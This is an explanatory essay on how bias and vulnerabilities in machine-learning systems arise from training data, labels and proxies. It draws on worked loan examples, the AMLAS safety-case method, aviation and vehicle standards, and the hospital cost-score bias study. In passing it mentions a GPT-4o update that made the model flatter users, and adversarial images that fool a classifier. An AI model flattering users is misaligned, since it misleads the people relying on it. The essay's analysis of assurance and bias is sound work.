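# Checking the data rather than the code: where bias and vulnerabilities in AI systems come from

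## How a trained system differs from a written program

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. Banks score loan applications this way, and the language models behind chatbots are built the same way on a far larger scale. People deciding whether to rely on such a system want assurance, meaning evidence and argument that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. For ordinary software, much of that evidence comes from reading the program. A trained system also contains a program, but most of its behavior depends on numbers that no programmer chose. The computer derives those numbers from the examples, so many engineers want to examine the examples first.

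### What a reader can find in source code

Suppose a bank's lending policy requires a customer's monthly income to be at least four times the monthly loan repayment. A programmer writes this as one line: approve if income ≥ 4 × repayment. In code review, people or tools read such lines to find faults before the program runs. A reviewer can find the line that implements the policy and compare the two. If customers who earn 4.5 times their repayment later complain that they were refused, an engineer can trace the refusals to that line, see that someone typed 5 instead of 4, and fix the error for every later customer with one change.

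This kind of tracing is compulsory in aviation. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires developers to maintain links in both directions between requirements, source code and tests, as Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel explain in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022). For more critical software, developers must also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. A loan program, for example, may handle joint applicants in one set of lines and single applicants in another. If nobody tests a joint application, the tests will miss any fault or unintended function in the lines that handle it.

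### How training sets the weights

Training replaces the 4 in the bank's rule with a number that a second program, the training program, finds. The bank gathers past applications and its loan officers' decisions on them. These examples are the training data, and the answer attached to each one, here "approve" or "refuse", is its label. The model's adjustable numbers are its weights. The training program runs the examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the labels (the loss), changes the weights a little to reduce the loss, and repeats. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic, means adjusting millions or billions of weights this way.

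A trained system can use any pattern that lowers the loss. The National Academies mention an image system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. It learned to do this because snow and bears appeared together often enough in the pictures, without anyone writing a rule about snow.

The training code can be very short. In *microgpt*, Karpathy (2026) published a single 200-line file that trains and runs a small language model, and described everything beyond it as "just efficiency". A reviewer could read the whole file and understand how training proceeds but still be unable to predict what the model will write, because that depends on the documents it learns from. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point about industrial systems, where a few function calls are enough and the predictive power comes from the training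 data.

Language models usually go through two training phases. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict each next word in a huge body of text from the words before it. No one has to label anything by hand, since the text supplies the right answer. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good replies. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward for each output replaces the label. All of these stages can change the same weights, so a fault in the finished model may have entered at any of them.

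### One training program, two sets of loan decisions

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows how much a trained system depends on its data. The bank keeps its rule but lets a training program choose the number: approve if income ≥ w × repayment, where w is the model's only weight. The program tries every value of w from 1 to 8 in steps of 0.5 and counts how many past decisions the rule gets wrong for each. It keeps the lowest value that gives the fewest mistakes.

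The bank has two branches, North and South, each with records of six applications. The incomes and repayments are the same at both branches, but the officers at South were stricter.

| Income as a multiple of repayment | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's past decisions | refuse | refuse | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| South's past decisions | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve | approve |

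On North's records, the rule with w = 1 approves everyone, so it makes two mistakes. At w = 2.5 it makes one, and at w = 3.5 it makes none, so the program keeps 3.5. On South's records, the same program starts with four mistakes and first reaches zero at w = 5.5.

A customer applies with a monthly income of $4,500 and a repayment of $1,000. North's model approves the loan because it requires an income of $3,500 for that repayment, while South's requires $5,500 and refuses it. A reviewer who compared the two installations line by line would find the same code, working as its programmer intended, and each model reproduces its own branch's history without error.

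The code does decide some cases. On North's records, 4 fits just as well as 3.5, and the program keeps 3.5 only because it comes first. A customer at 3.8 would get a loan under one value and be refused under the other, and the records include nobody between 3 and 4 to show which value is better. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally good models give the same person conflicting answers.

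Both data and code can lead models to disagree about the same person, and the data's share can be large. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) studied a dataset for predicting people's incomes that had missing entries. Depending on how they filled the gaps, between 14% and 24% of people were open to conflicting predictions. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) compares 253 models trained on one fixed sample of 7,000 people with 253 models that were each trained on a fresh sample of the same size. The models trained on fresh samples disagreed more about individuals. They also included the most accurate model in the experiment, at about 78%, so worse models don't fully explain the disagreement.

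Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, write the relation as f = A(D). A fixed learning algorithm A, applied to a dataset D, gives a model f. In their illustration a company uses its current salaries to set pay for new employees, and changing two of the recorded salaries moves one newcomer's predicted pay from $73,000 to about $78,000. For linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, they show exactly how a label travels into a prediction:

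ŷ = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

Here ŷ is the prediction for the new person, the y's are the labels in the training data, and each z is a factor that depends on the recorded characteristics of the new person and of the people in the data, but not on the labels. If the factor for a past employee is 0.1, and discrimination lowered that employee's salary by $10,000, the new person's offer is $1,000 lower. The arithmetic is correct, but it carries the old unfairness into new offers at a rate that anyone with the data can calculate.

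### Where tracing breaks off

An auditor who opened South's model would see the number 5.5 and could ask why the branch demands so much, but only because the model has a single weight with a plain meaning. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match a neural network's weights to the particular functions they perform, so engineers cannot make the link that DO-178C requires between a requirement and the code behind it. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers can trace a requirement to training examples and test cases, but typically not to the lines of code or the parts of the model that satisfy it. They can therefore show that the system handles particular cases correctly, but not that it will do so for every case of that kind.

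Measuring how much of the code the tests run also helps little. A typical neural network performs much the same sequence of multiplications and additions whatever the input, and Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding that one randomly picked input ran 100% of a network's code. They find a way to certify such a component under the existing aviation rules, but only at the second lowest of five levels of criticality, where the standard drops the objectives for detailed requirements, which a network cannot meet.

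There are two other kinds of check. Behavioral testing involves running the finished model on chosen inputs and judging its outputs, for example by giving both branches' models the customer at 4.5 and comparing the results. Data review involves examining the source, content, labels and coverage of the training data. Here, a reviewer would compare the two branches' records and easily see the different decisions at 4 and 5.

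Testing the model and reviewing the data both require a standard independent of the officers' decisions. If the bank tests South's model on further decisions by South's officers, the model will score well, because the same people supplied the training labels and the test answers. A data reviewer also cannot determine from the records alone which branch was right. Someone has to check the lending policy or find out which borrowers repaid.

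### Bias and vulnerability

Suppose that South serves a neighborhood of recent immigrants, and that its officers required more of them than North's officers required of everyone else. South's model now applies that higher standard to each new applicant. This is algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors or burdens that fall more heavily on one group than another. It affects ordinary applications every working day and doesn't require an attacker.

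A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a person or an unusual input make a system behave harmfully. The loan program has one. Both models approve any applicant who enters a repayment of zero, since any income is at least 5.5 times zero. A code reviewer could catch this and add a line that rejects zeros. Other vulnerabilities are in the weights, where there is no line of code to fix. The National Academies reproduce an example involving AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. The network classified a picture of a school bus correctly, but after researchers slightly altered the pixels, it classified the picture as an ostrich, even though the two versions look identical to a person.

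Bias and vulnerability need different tests. A bias affects ordinary cases, so testers can find it by comparing results between groups, provided they know who belongs to which group and have a sound measure of the right result. A vulnerability may not change any ordinary result, so testers have to try the triggering input or something close to it, and there are usually far too many possible inputs to try them all.

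### From collecting data to retraining

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the life of a trained system into four stages. In data management, developers collect, clean and label examples, sometimes create artificial ones for situations that are rare or dangerous to record, and set some examples aside for testing. In model learning, they choose a type of model and train it. In verification, they test the model on the examples they set aside, because a model can match its training data closely and still do badly on new cases. If it fails, they go back to the training or the data. Deployment puts the model into a working system alongside conventional software, and includes monitoring and later updates. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, includes testing throughout the lifecycle and recommends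 that different people build and verify a model.

Monitoring matters because the world can move away from the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it meets in use. The National Academies give three causes:

- The training data may leave out conditions that the system later meets, such as stop signs in bad weather.
- Developers may have trained on simulations that differ from reality.
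- Cases that were rare in training may become common, as when a medical imaging system built on a university hospital's patients goes to a hospital that treats mainly veterans or rural patients. Training tends to accept more errors on rare cases in return for fewer on common ones, so the error rate rises when the mix changes.

The bank could run into the first of these without changing its software. If interest rates rose and most new customers at North fell between 3 and 4, where the model has none of its six examples, who got a loan would mostly depend on the program's rule of keeping the first good value.

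The usual remedy is to collect new examples and retrain. Retraining changes the model's weights, which can cause a regression, a failure in something that worked before the update. OpenAI found this in 2025 when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users. Retraining can also preserve an old fault. If South retrains on last year's decisions, and its model made those decisions, the new labels will come from the old cutoff. The new model will then learn the officers' strictness from records that no longer show an officer making the choice.

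## The argument for examining data first

The bank's two models ran on identical code and differed only because their records did. Many engineers generalize from cases like this to trained systems as a whole. Their argument has five steps, and the fifth is the conclusion:

1. Assurance checks a system against its specification.
2. The specification of a trained component is its training data.
3. The code that trains the component is short, widely shared, and contains nothing about what the model will learn.
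4. Nobody can read the weights the way a reviewer reads code.
5. The evidence that the system is safe must therefore come mainly from its data.

The first four hold up with some repairs, but the fifth claims more than they support.

### Specifications and training data

Premise 1 describes ordinary engineering practice. But a system can meet its specification and still hurt someone if the people who wrote the specification overlooked a danger. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) mention a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Its use in clinics revealed a hazard that nobody had listed at the design stage: the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Testing only whether it reported cancer correctly would not have revealed this hazard.

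Safety engineers deal with this by also checking the specification. They list the ways the system could cause harm, derive requirements from those harms, and revisit the list when they find a new hazard. The premise holds with this added check, but assurance then depends on people imagining what could go wrong, and reviewing the code or the data is no substitute for that.

Premise 2 comes from the National Academies, who write that "ML components are specified by their training data." For example, no programmer can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so developers supply thousands of labeled pictures instead.

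Taken literally, though, the premise absurdly implies that South's model was faultless and the customers it refused had no grounds for complaint, because the model met its specification by reproducing its branch's records without error. Rare events are a further problem. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, observe that developers like to leave requirements implicit in the data, but that this makes it hard to assure a system against rare events such as accidents. If no child runs in front of the car in any training picture, the pictures don't specify what the car should do when one does.

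The National Academies ask for written requirements on what data to collect and how good the data must be, so they do not mean literally that the data is the specification. They also complain that most machine learning practice assumes someone has already collected the data. On this reading, a reviewer can compare the dataset with a written statement of what the system must do. The dataset shapes the model much as a detailed specification shapes a programmer's code, but it can fail to match that statement.

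### Code and weights

The two branches and Karpathy's 200-line training file are good evidence for premise 3, but training code is not the only code involved. Developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller one in the vehicle. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn that differences between the two environments can alter the model's behavior. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car whose computer needs a lighter software library, which stores each weight less precisely. The converted model may perform worse than the one the developers tested, and studying the training data would not reveal this. Several real failures have had causes outside the data.

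The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore expects developers to document every such conversion and show that it does not degrade the model. Code review and tests on the final hardware can catch many of these faults, so the code still needs to be read. Premise 3 shows only that reading it is not enough, because a reviewer who has read every line of the bank's program still doesn't know whether a customer needs 3.5 or 5.5 times the repayment.

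As for premise 4, some models are readable. Hawkins and colleagues point to decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. When a tree has only a few inputs, doctors can follow the reasons for its prediction. Neural networks are much harder to follow, but engineers can sometimes prove things about them without reading them. In formal verification, a program proves mathematically that a model's output will stay the same under every change of a specified kind.

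Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with fog. Engineers build a model of fog with an adjustable strength, ε, and add it to the pictures in a test set. They prove that no fog weaker than a given ε can make the network misclassify any of those pictures. In their example, performance falls below the required level once ε exceeds 0.5. If the fog on the car's routes stays below that, the engineers have a guarantee, but it covers only the pictures in the set and depends on how closely the modelled fog resembles real fog.

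Such proofs don't yet scale. The National Academies found in 2025 that researchers were still testing their methods on small image datasets, orders of magnitude below the scale of the networks that recognize objects in practice. The Academies also judged meaningful safety guarantees for large language models infeasible with existing methods. They describe techniques that trace an output to the training examples that most influenced it, and compare these techniques to debuggers for data, but using them takes a lot of human labor. Premise 4 therefore applies to large networks and the tools available today. Better tracing would weaken the premise but make data review more useful, since an engineer could go straight from a bad output to the examples behind it.

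### Whether testing matters more

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because they leave out behavioral testing. An engineer who can't read the weights can still run the model and see what it does. Testing also shows the combined effect of the data, code, training run and conversion, while data review covers only the data.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has pressed this objection against a draft standard for aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the draft emphasizes how developers build a model over evaluation of the model that will fly. The FAA has described six characteristics on which it expects evidence:

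- how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its intended conditions
- its expected error
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much an output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs

Only the last is about the data alone.

Data review is also a poor way to predict a model's behavior. Training involves chance, so the same dataset can produce many different models. The National Academies note that it is often unclear which aspects of the data influence a model. A reviewer who finds a thousand wrong labels may be unable to tell which outputs they will spoil. Hawkins and colleagues, who put great weight on data, concede that data alone cannot guarantee that a model meets its safety requirements.

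Defenders of the conclusion can reply that testing needs good data too. South's model passes every test for which South's officers supply the answers. Covering the possible inputs is also expensive. Hawkins and colleagues consider a system that recognizes 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather, with eight degrees of concealment behind other objects:

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

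Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that the error rate within one combination is below 5%. The model must then get 59 independent pictures right without a mistake, because a model that erred 5% of the time would do so with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Testing every combination this way takes 994,504 pictures.

Testing practice has gaps as well. According to the National Academies, researchers mostly measure a model's accuracy at its own task. There is little guidance on evaluating it inside the complete system, and researchers have largely neglected how systems handle unforeseen conditions. Engineers may also not know why a test failed, and they often repair the model with new data.

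All of this shows that testing is not enough, but not that data review could replace it as the main evidence. The argument does support examining the data before training, when a missing kind of picture is easiest to add. The decision to release the model should then rest heavily on tests of the finished product, using test data that someone has examined just as carefully.

### From Software 2.0 to data-centric governance

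The idea reached safety engineering from several sources. In his 2017 essay "Software 2.0", Karpathy described the dataset as part of a neural network's source code, and training as the step that compiles it into a working program. He was writing about how programmers would work in future, with safety as a side issue. In 2020 the safety engineers Alastair Faulkner and Mark Nicholson published *Data-Centric Safety*, a book about managing data as a source of risk in its own right. The book also covers systems without machine learning, where a wrong database entry can still cause an accident.

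The phrase "data-centric AI" spread in 2021 through a campaign by Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and entrepreneur. Ng urged developers to keep the model fixed and improve the data, especially by making labels consistent. He also helped run a competition in which all entrants used the same model and could change only the dataset. The campaign aimed to improve performance. Gains made this way show how much the data matter, but a model can become more accurate overall and still fail in the few situations where failure is fatal.

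In *Data-Centric Governance*, McGregor and Hostetler (2023) propose turning each requirement that an organization sets for its AI systems into a dataset and a calculation to run on it, and repeating the calculation after every change to the system. They compare two fictitious companies that both require "fairness across demographic groups". The first defines this as statistically equivalent error rates, builds datasets divided by group, and measures the rates before release. The second only checks that its model doesn't take sensitive traits as inputs. It misses that users' locations are correlated with those traits, which makes location a proxy, a feature that stands in for a sensitive trait. As a result, the second company releases a biased product.

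Despite its name, this approach is closer to behavioral testing than to data review, because its datasets are mainly for judging the finished model. McGregor and Hostetler don't want builders to have access to them, since even comparing several models' scores can lead a team to fit its product to the test. They also describe a "data paradox" in which the most realistic data come from a system already in use, but nobody can responsibly release the system without realistic data. They recommend that a company with data from one country sell there first and run pilot programs elsewhere, collecting data as it goes. Their example companies are invented, so they illustrate the approach but aren't evidence of how well it works in practice.

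### AMLAS and its safety case

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, puts much of the argument into practice. The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Its product is a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. There are six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the trained component must meet, and describe the conditions it will work in.
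2. **Requirements.** They translate these into quantities they can measure on a model.
3. **Data management.** They write requirements for the data, assemble three separate datasets and check them.
4. **Model learning.** Developers train candidate models on the first dataset, compare them on the second, and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** The chosen model faces the third dataset, which a team independent of the developers has filled with difficult but realistic cases. Engineers add mathematical proofs where they can.
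6. **Deployment.** They install the model on its final hardware, test it again and plan how to monitor it.

If the team finds a problem at any stage, it may have to return to an earlier one. Developers must know nothing about the third dataset, because otherwise they could train a model to handle one difficult picture without fixing the underlying weakness.

Every stage contributes a piece of the safety case, which is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. Engineers split each claim into smaller ones until they reach claims that a document or test result can support. For instance, they split the claim that the data are sufficient into the claim that the data requirements are strict enough to make a safe model possible and the claim that the data meet those requirements. A critic who doubts the conclusion can then look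 for the particular claim that fails.

### How a safety requirement becomes a labeling rule

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At 50 meters, its object detector must identify the people on or near the crossing "in their correct position". Engineers can't test a model against that phrase until they define it. The detector draws a box around each person it finds, so the second stage defines the phrase as a limit on the box, which may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The engineers also require the detector to notice people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and to perform as required in any expected lighting and for any pose.

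The requirements also affect how people label the pictures. Suppose the detector must place every pedestrian within 50 centimeters of their true position. A person with an outstretched arm takes up more room than that. If one labeler marks the middle of the body and another marks the hand, their answers can differ by more than the permitted error, and the model will learn from both. Hawkins and colleagues therefore propose requiring labelers to record each pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the roadway, which is also the part a passing car would reach first.

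A code reviewer could confirm that the program reads the recorded positions correctly, but would have no reason to suspect that the labelers had followed two conventions. A data reviewer could discover the two conventions by comparing the labels with the pictures. Behavioral testing might reveal unexplained errors of half a meter, or it might mislead everyone if the test labels mixed the same conventions.

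### Four demands on the data

AMLAS sorts its data requirements under four headings. Relevance is how well the data match the conditions of use. Completeness is whether they cover the ways those conditions can vary. Balance concerns how many examples there are of each kind, and accuracy includes the correctness of the labels.

Hawkins and colleagues cite two medical systems that show why the last two matter. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a model to detect acute kidney failure and reported impressive results, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. Anyone who counted the records by sex could have seen the problem. If the test patients had the same mix, an overall score would have reflected almost entirely men's results, so a tester would have had to score women separately to find any resulting weakness. The other system analyzed images of the retina. Researchers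 first labeled each image by majority vote of three specialists, then replaced those labels with ones the same specialists had settled by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the new labels.

Paterson and colleagues apply all four demands to a detector for stop signs. Once the car is within 80 meters of a sign on its path, the detector must find the sign in 95% of video frames. It may falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must locate real signs to within 1.2 meters. Engineers would derive figures like these from the number of signs a careful driver misses, the number of frames in which each sign appears, and the distance the car needs to stop.

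| Demand | Requirement for the stop-sign data | What the engineers find and do |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so they remove signs that the UK does not use |
| Completeness | There are samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, concealment and damage | Too few samples show heavy rain, so they add artificial ones |
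| Balance | Each sign in the highway code has the same number of samples | Some wildlife warnings are rare, so they merge them into one class. Speed limits are too common, so they leave some out |
| Accuracy | Each labeled box contains the entire stop sign, even if something hides part of it | They train the labelers and check a random sample of the boxes |

The conditions in the second row have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. The remedies also have limitations. Artificial rain helps only if the network responds to it much as it would to real rain. Merging the wildlife warnings evens out the numbers, but the model then can't distinguish between the animals, which is acceptable only if the car should respond to all of them the same way.

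### What AMLAS leaves to judgment

The method requires engineers to justify their decisions but rarely determines what those decisions should be. It provides no general figure for acceptable risk. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking one from an existing system, a published standard, or the views of experts and users. The safety case also depends on someone having already correctly identified the hazards of the whole vehicle.

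Choosing a measure is difficult too. In the stop-sign example, engineers combine the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, and demand at least 0.90. The score rises when the detector misses fewer signs, reports fewer false ones or draws better boxes, so an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. It also judges boxes by their overlap in the image:

overlap score = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one box

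If the correct box is 10 pixels square and the detector's box is the same size but 2 pixels too far right, the score is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. The sign's distance determines whether those 2 pixels amount to more than 1.2 meters on the road. Engineers have to show that a detector scoring 0.90 meets all three original requirements. Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 that relying heavily on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their tests but still behave in unintended ways.

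Developers must also decide when to stop collecting data. Hawkins and colleagues say a complete dataset is impossible for most practical systems. Developers can't arrange for young children to run in front of fast cars, for example, so they must explain why the missing pictures don't matter or why simulated ones will do. Two competent teams could disagree about whether an explanation is good enough. Paterson and colleagues list how to justify the four data demands "from a safety perspective" among their open questions.

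Engineers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, automatic braking for pedestrians, and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. These projects show that people can follow the method and that it helps them connect hazards to requirements. To find out whether it prevents accidents, researchers would have to compare failure rates with those of similar projects that did not use it. AMLAS focuses mainly on models that learn from labeled examples before release, and Paterson and colleagues say that large language models are not their primary concern. The stop-sign engineers could list six conditions that matter to their detector, but it is hard to see how anyone could complete such a list for a chatbot that people may ask about anything.

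### Standards for cars and aircraft

For cars, the closest counterpart is *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024 as an extension of its existing vehicle safety standards. AI has so many uses in vehicles, and changes so quickly, that ISO considered it impossible to set detailed requirements for acceptably low risk. Each project must instead construct its own assurance argument. A long chapter covers datasets, from safety analysis through design and checking to maintenance. Other chapters cover testing, monitoring in use, and confidence in the software that developers use for training, so data review is one source of evidence among several.

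ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026 but has abandoned both planned successors. The second, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, was to contain general requirements, and ISO dropped it on March 16. The 2024 edition remains the published one.

Aircraft makers are still waiting for their standard, which the FAA has criticized. In 2019 two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organization EUROCAE, set up a joint committee to write it, under the name ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. A committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contrasts source code that engineers can trace to requirements with a model whose detailed design comes from a machine. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and its page,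 EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of December 31, 2026. Companion reports with use cases and supporting information are due in mid-2027.

The first edition will cover only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also go no higher than the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. Information security is outside its scope, and the committee is preparing a separate report on it.

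Regulators are moving at different speeds. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet answered the public comments by September 2026. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The FAA is proceeding case by case, and has agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, on how to show that a small neural network meets existing regulations. The network suggests a cruising altitude, which the pilot can ignore. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and the conditions it is intended for, an account of its training data and training process, and test results. The network does the job of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. Testers could in principle use that algorithm to calculate the right answer for any input, but no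 such algorithm exists for recognizing a pedestrian.

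## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Although a person can tell whether a picture shows a pedestrian by looking at it, nobody can tell from a patient's file how much care the patient will need next year. Developers who want to predict need must therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity to use in its place. The hospital risk score that made this problem famous used cost as its proxy.

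Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals buy risk scores to help decide who gets them. By industry estimates, these scores cover about 200 million people a year. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, showed that one of the most widely used scores favored White patients over Black patients who were just as ill. The paper does not name the seller, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, citing the Wall Street Journal, identifies it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

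### Sicker patients at the same score

Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial score works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had this score's inputs, outputs and the quantity it predicted, as well as records of what happened to the patients. They studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

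The test was to take Black and White patients with the same score and compare how ill they were in the year that the score covered. If the score measures need equally well for both groups, then at every score R the average illness H should match:

average H for Black patients at R = average H for White patients at R

This property is calibration, one of several measures of fairness that cannot always be satisfied at once. The score was not calibrated by race. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anemia. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate from earlier medical studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference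 in mortality.

The researchers also simulated how the gap affected enrollment in the program. They replaced a healthier White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would enroll automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap was, but it is not a forecast of what a better score would do. The simulation used the number of conditions each patient actually had, which cannot be known in advance, and it never brought in sick White patients from below the cutoff.

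### How an accurate prediction became a biased one

The model's inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, all taken from a year of insurance claims. The developers left race out. They used each patient's total medical spending in the following year as the label.

The score predicted spending with little racial bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

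Cost was a biased measure of illness because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on others with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely reasons that apply even to insured patients, including distance from clinics, jobs and child care that make appointments hard to keep, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudices.

A simplified example shows how this turns into bias. Suppose each unit of illness leads to $1,000 of spending for patients in group A and $700 for patients in group B. The hospital enrolls anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000.

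- Group A qualifies at 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 units of illness.
- Group B qualifies at 10,000 ÷ 700 ≈ 14.3 units.

A patient in group B with 12 units of illness has a predicted cost of $8,400 and is not selected, while a patient in group A with 11 units has a predicted cost of $11,000 and is selected. Both predictions are exactly right, so making the model more accurate cannot help. Removing the group from the model's inputs doesn't help much either if they still include last year's spending, which was also lower for group B.

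The invented ratio is close to the real one. White patients in the study averaged 1.20 active conditions and $7,540 in costs, or about $6,300 per condition. Black patients averaged 1.90 conditions and $8,442, or about $4,400 per condition. The comparison is crude because people with no chronic illness also cost money. Black patients cost more overall because they were sicker, so a reviewer who compared only spending would have seen no sign of a shortfall.

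### Retraining on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. They used two thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing, and again left race out of the inputs. One of the labels was avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospitalizations.

| Label | Black patients among the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in that top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that top 3% |
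|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top risk group. The new group accounted for less of the spending, which matters only if the program exists to find expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues think cost was a reasonable choice on its face, since saving money was part of the aim and the whole industry used it. But they also cite evidence that these programs do not lower total costs. The programs work mainly by preventing the emergencies that put people in the hospital, so even a manager who cared only about money had reason to prefer predicting chronic conditions.

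Later accounts sometimes confuse the two sets of results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the rise from 17.7% to 46.5% to relabeling, but those figures come from the swapping simulation. The retrained models changed the mix of patients much less.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients from its national data. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to replace the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that it caused most of the bias.

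Human judgment corrected far less of the bias. Doctors made many of the final enrollment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients in the program were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have given 26.9%.

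The number of recorded chronic conditions is also a proxy for illness. A condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that substandard care leads to underdiagnosis. If Black patients at this hospital had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was wider than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate their needs. The count also gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure.

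### Why more data or cleaner data would not have helped

The kidney failure model had too few women in its training data, and the retina system first learned from unreliable labels. The cost score had neither fault. Adding more Black patients to its training data would have helped the model predict their lower spending more accurately. An auditor could have checked every dollar against the insurers' accounts and found no errors, and the score would still have been biased.

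Extra inputs can even make a risk score worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case to study how the choice of inputs matters when the label is biased. In the example above, last year's spending helps a model predict next year's spending partly because it shows which of two equally ill patients receives less care. An engineer who judged inputs by how much they improved the cost prediction would therefore keep it.

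Inputs can also act as proxies, and testers need a different method to find them. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examines language models that rate how urgently emergency patients need treatment. It uses 32 test features that should not directly affect the rating, including a patient's insurance and way of arriving at the hospital. A tester can change one of these features, keep the symptoms the same, and see whether the rating changes. Applied to the cost score, this method would show which inputs raise the predicted cost, but not that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

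### A data decision or a design decision

The researchers have located the fault in both the objective and the data. A summary of the study, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), puts the root cause in the objective function, the quantity that training optimizes, and not in "the underlying data." Nine months later, the full article said the remedy was to "change the data we feed the algorithm," meaning the labels.

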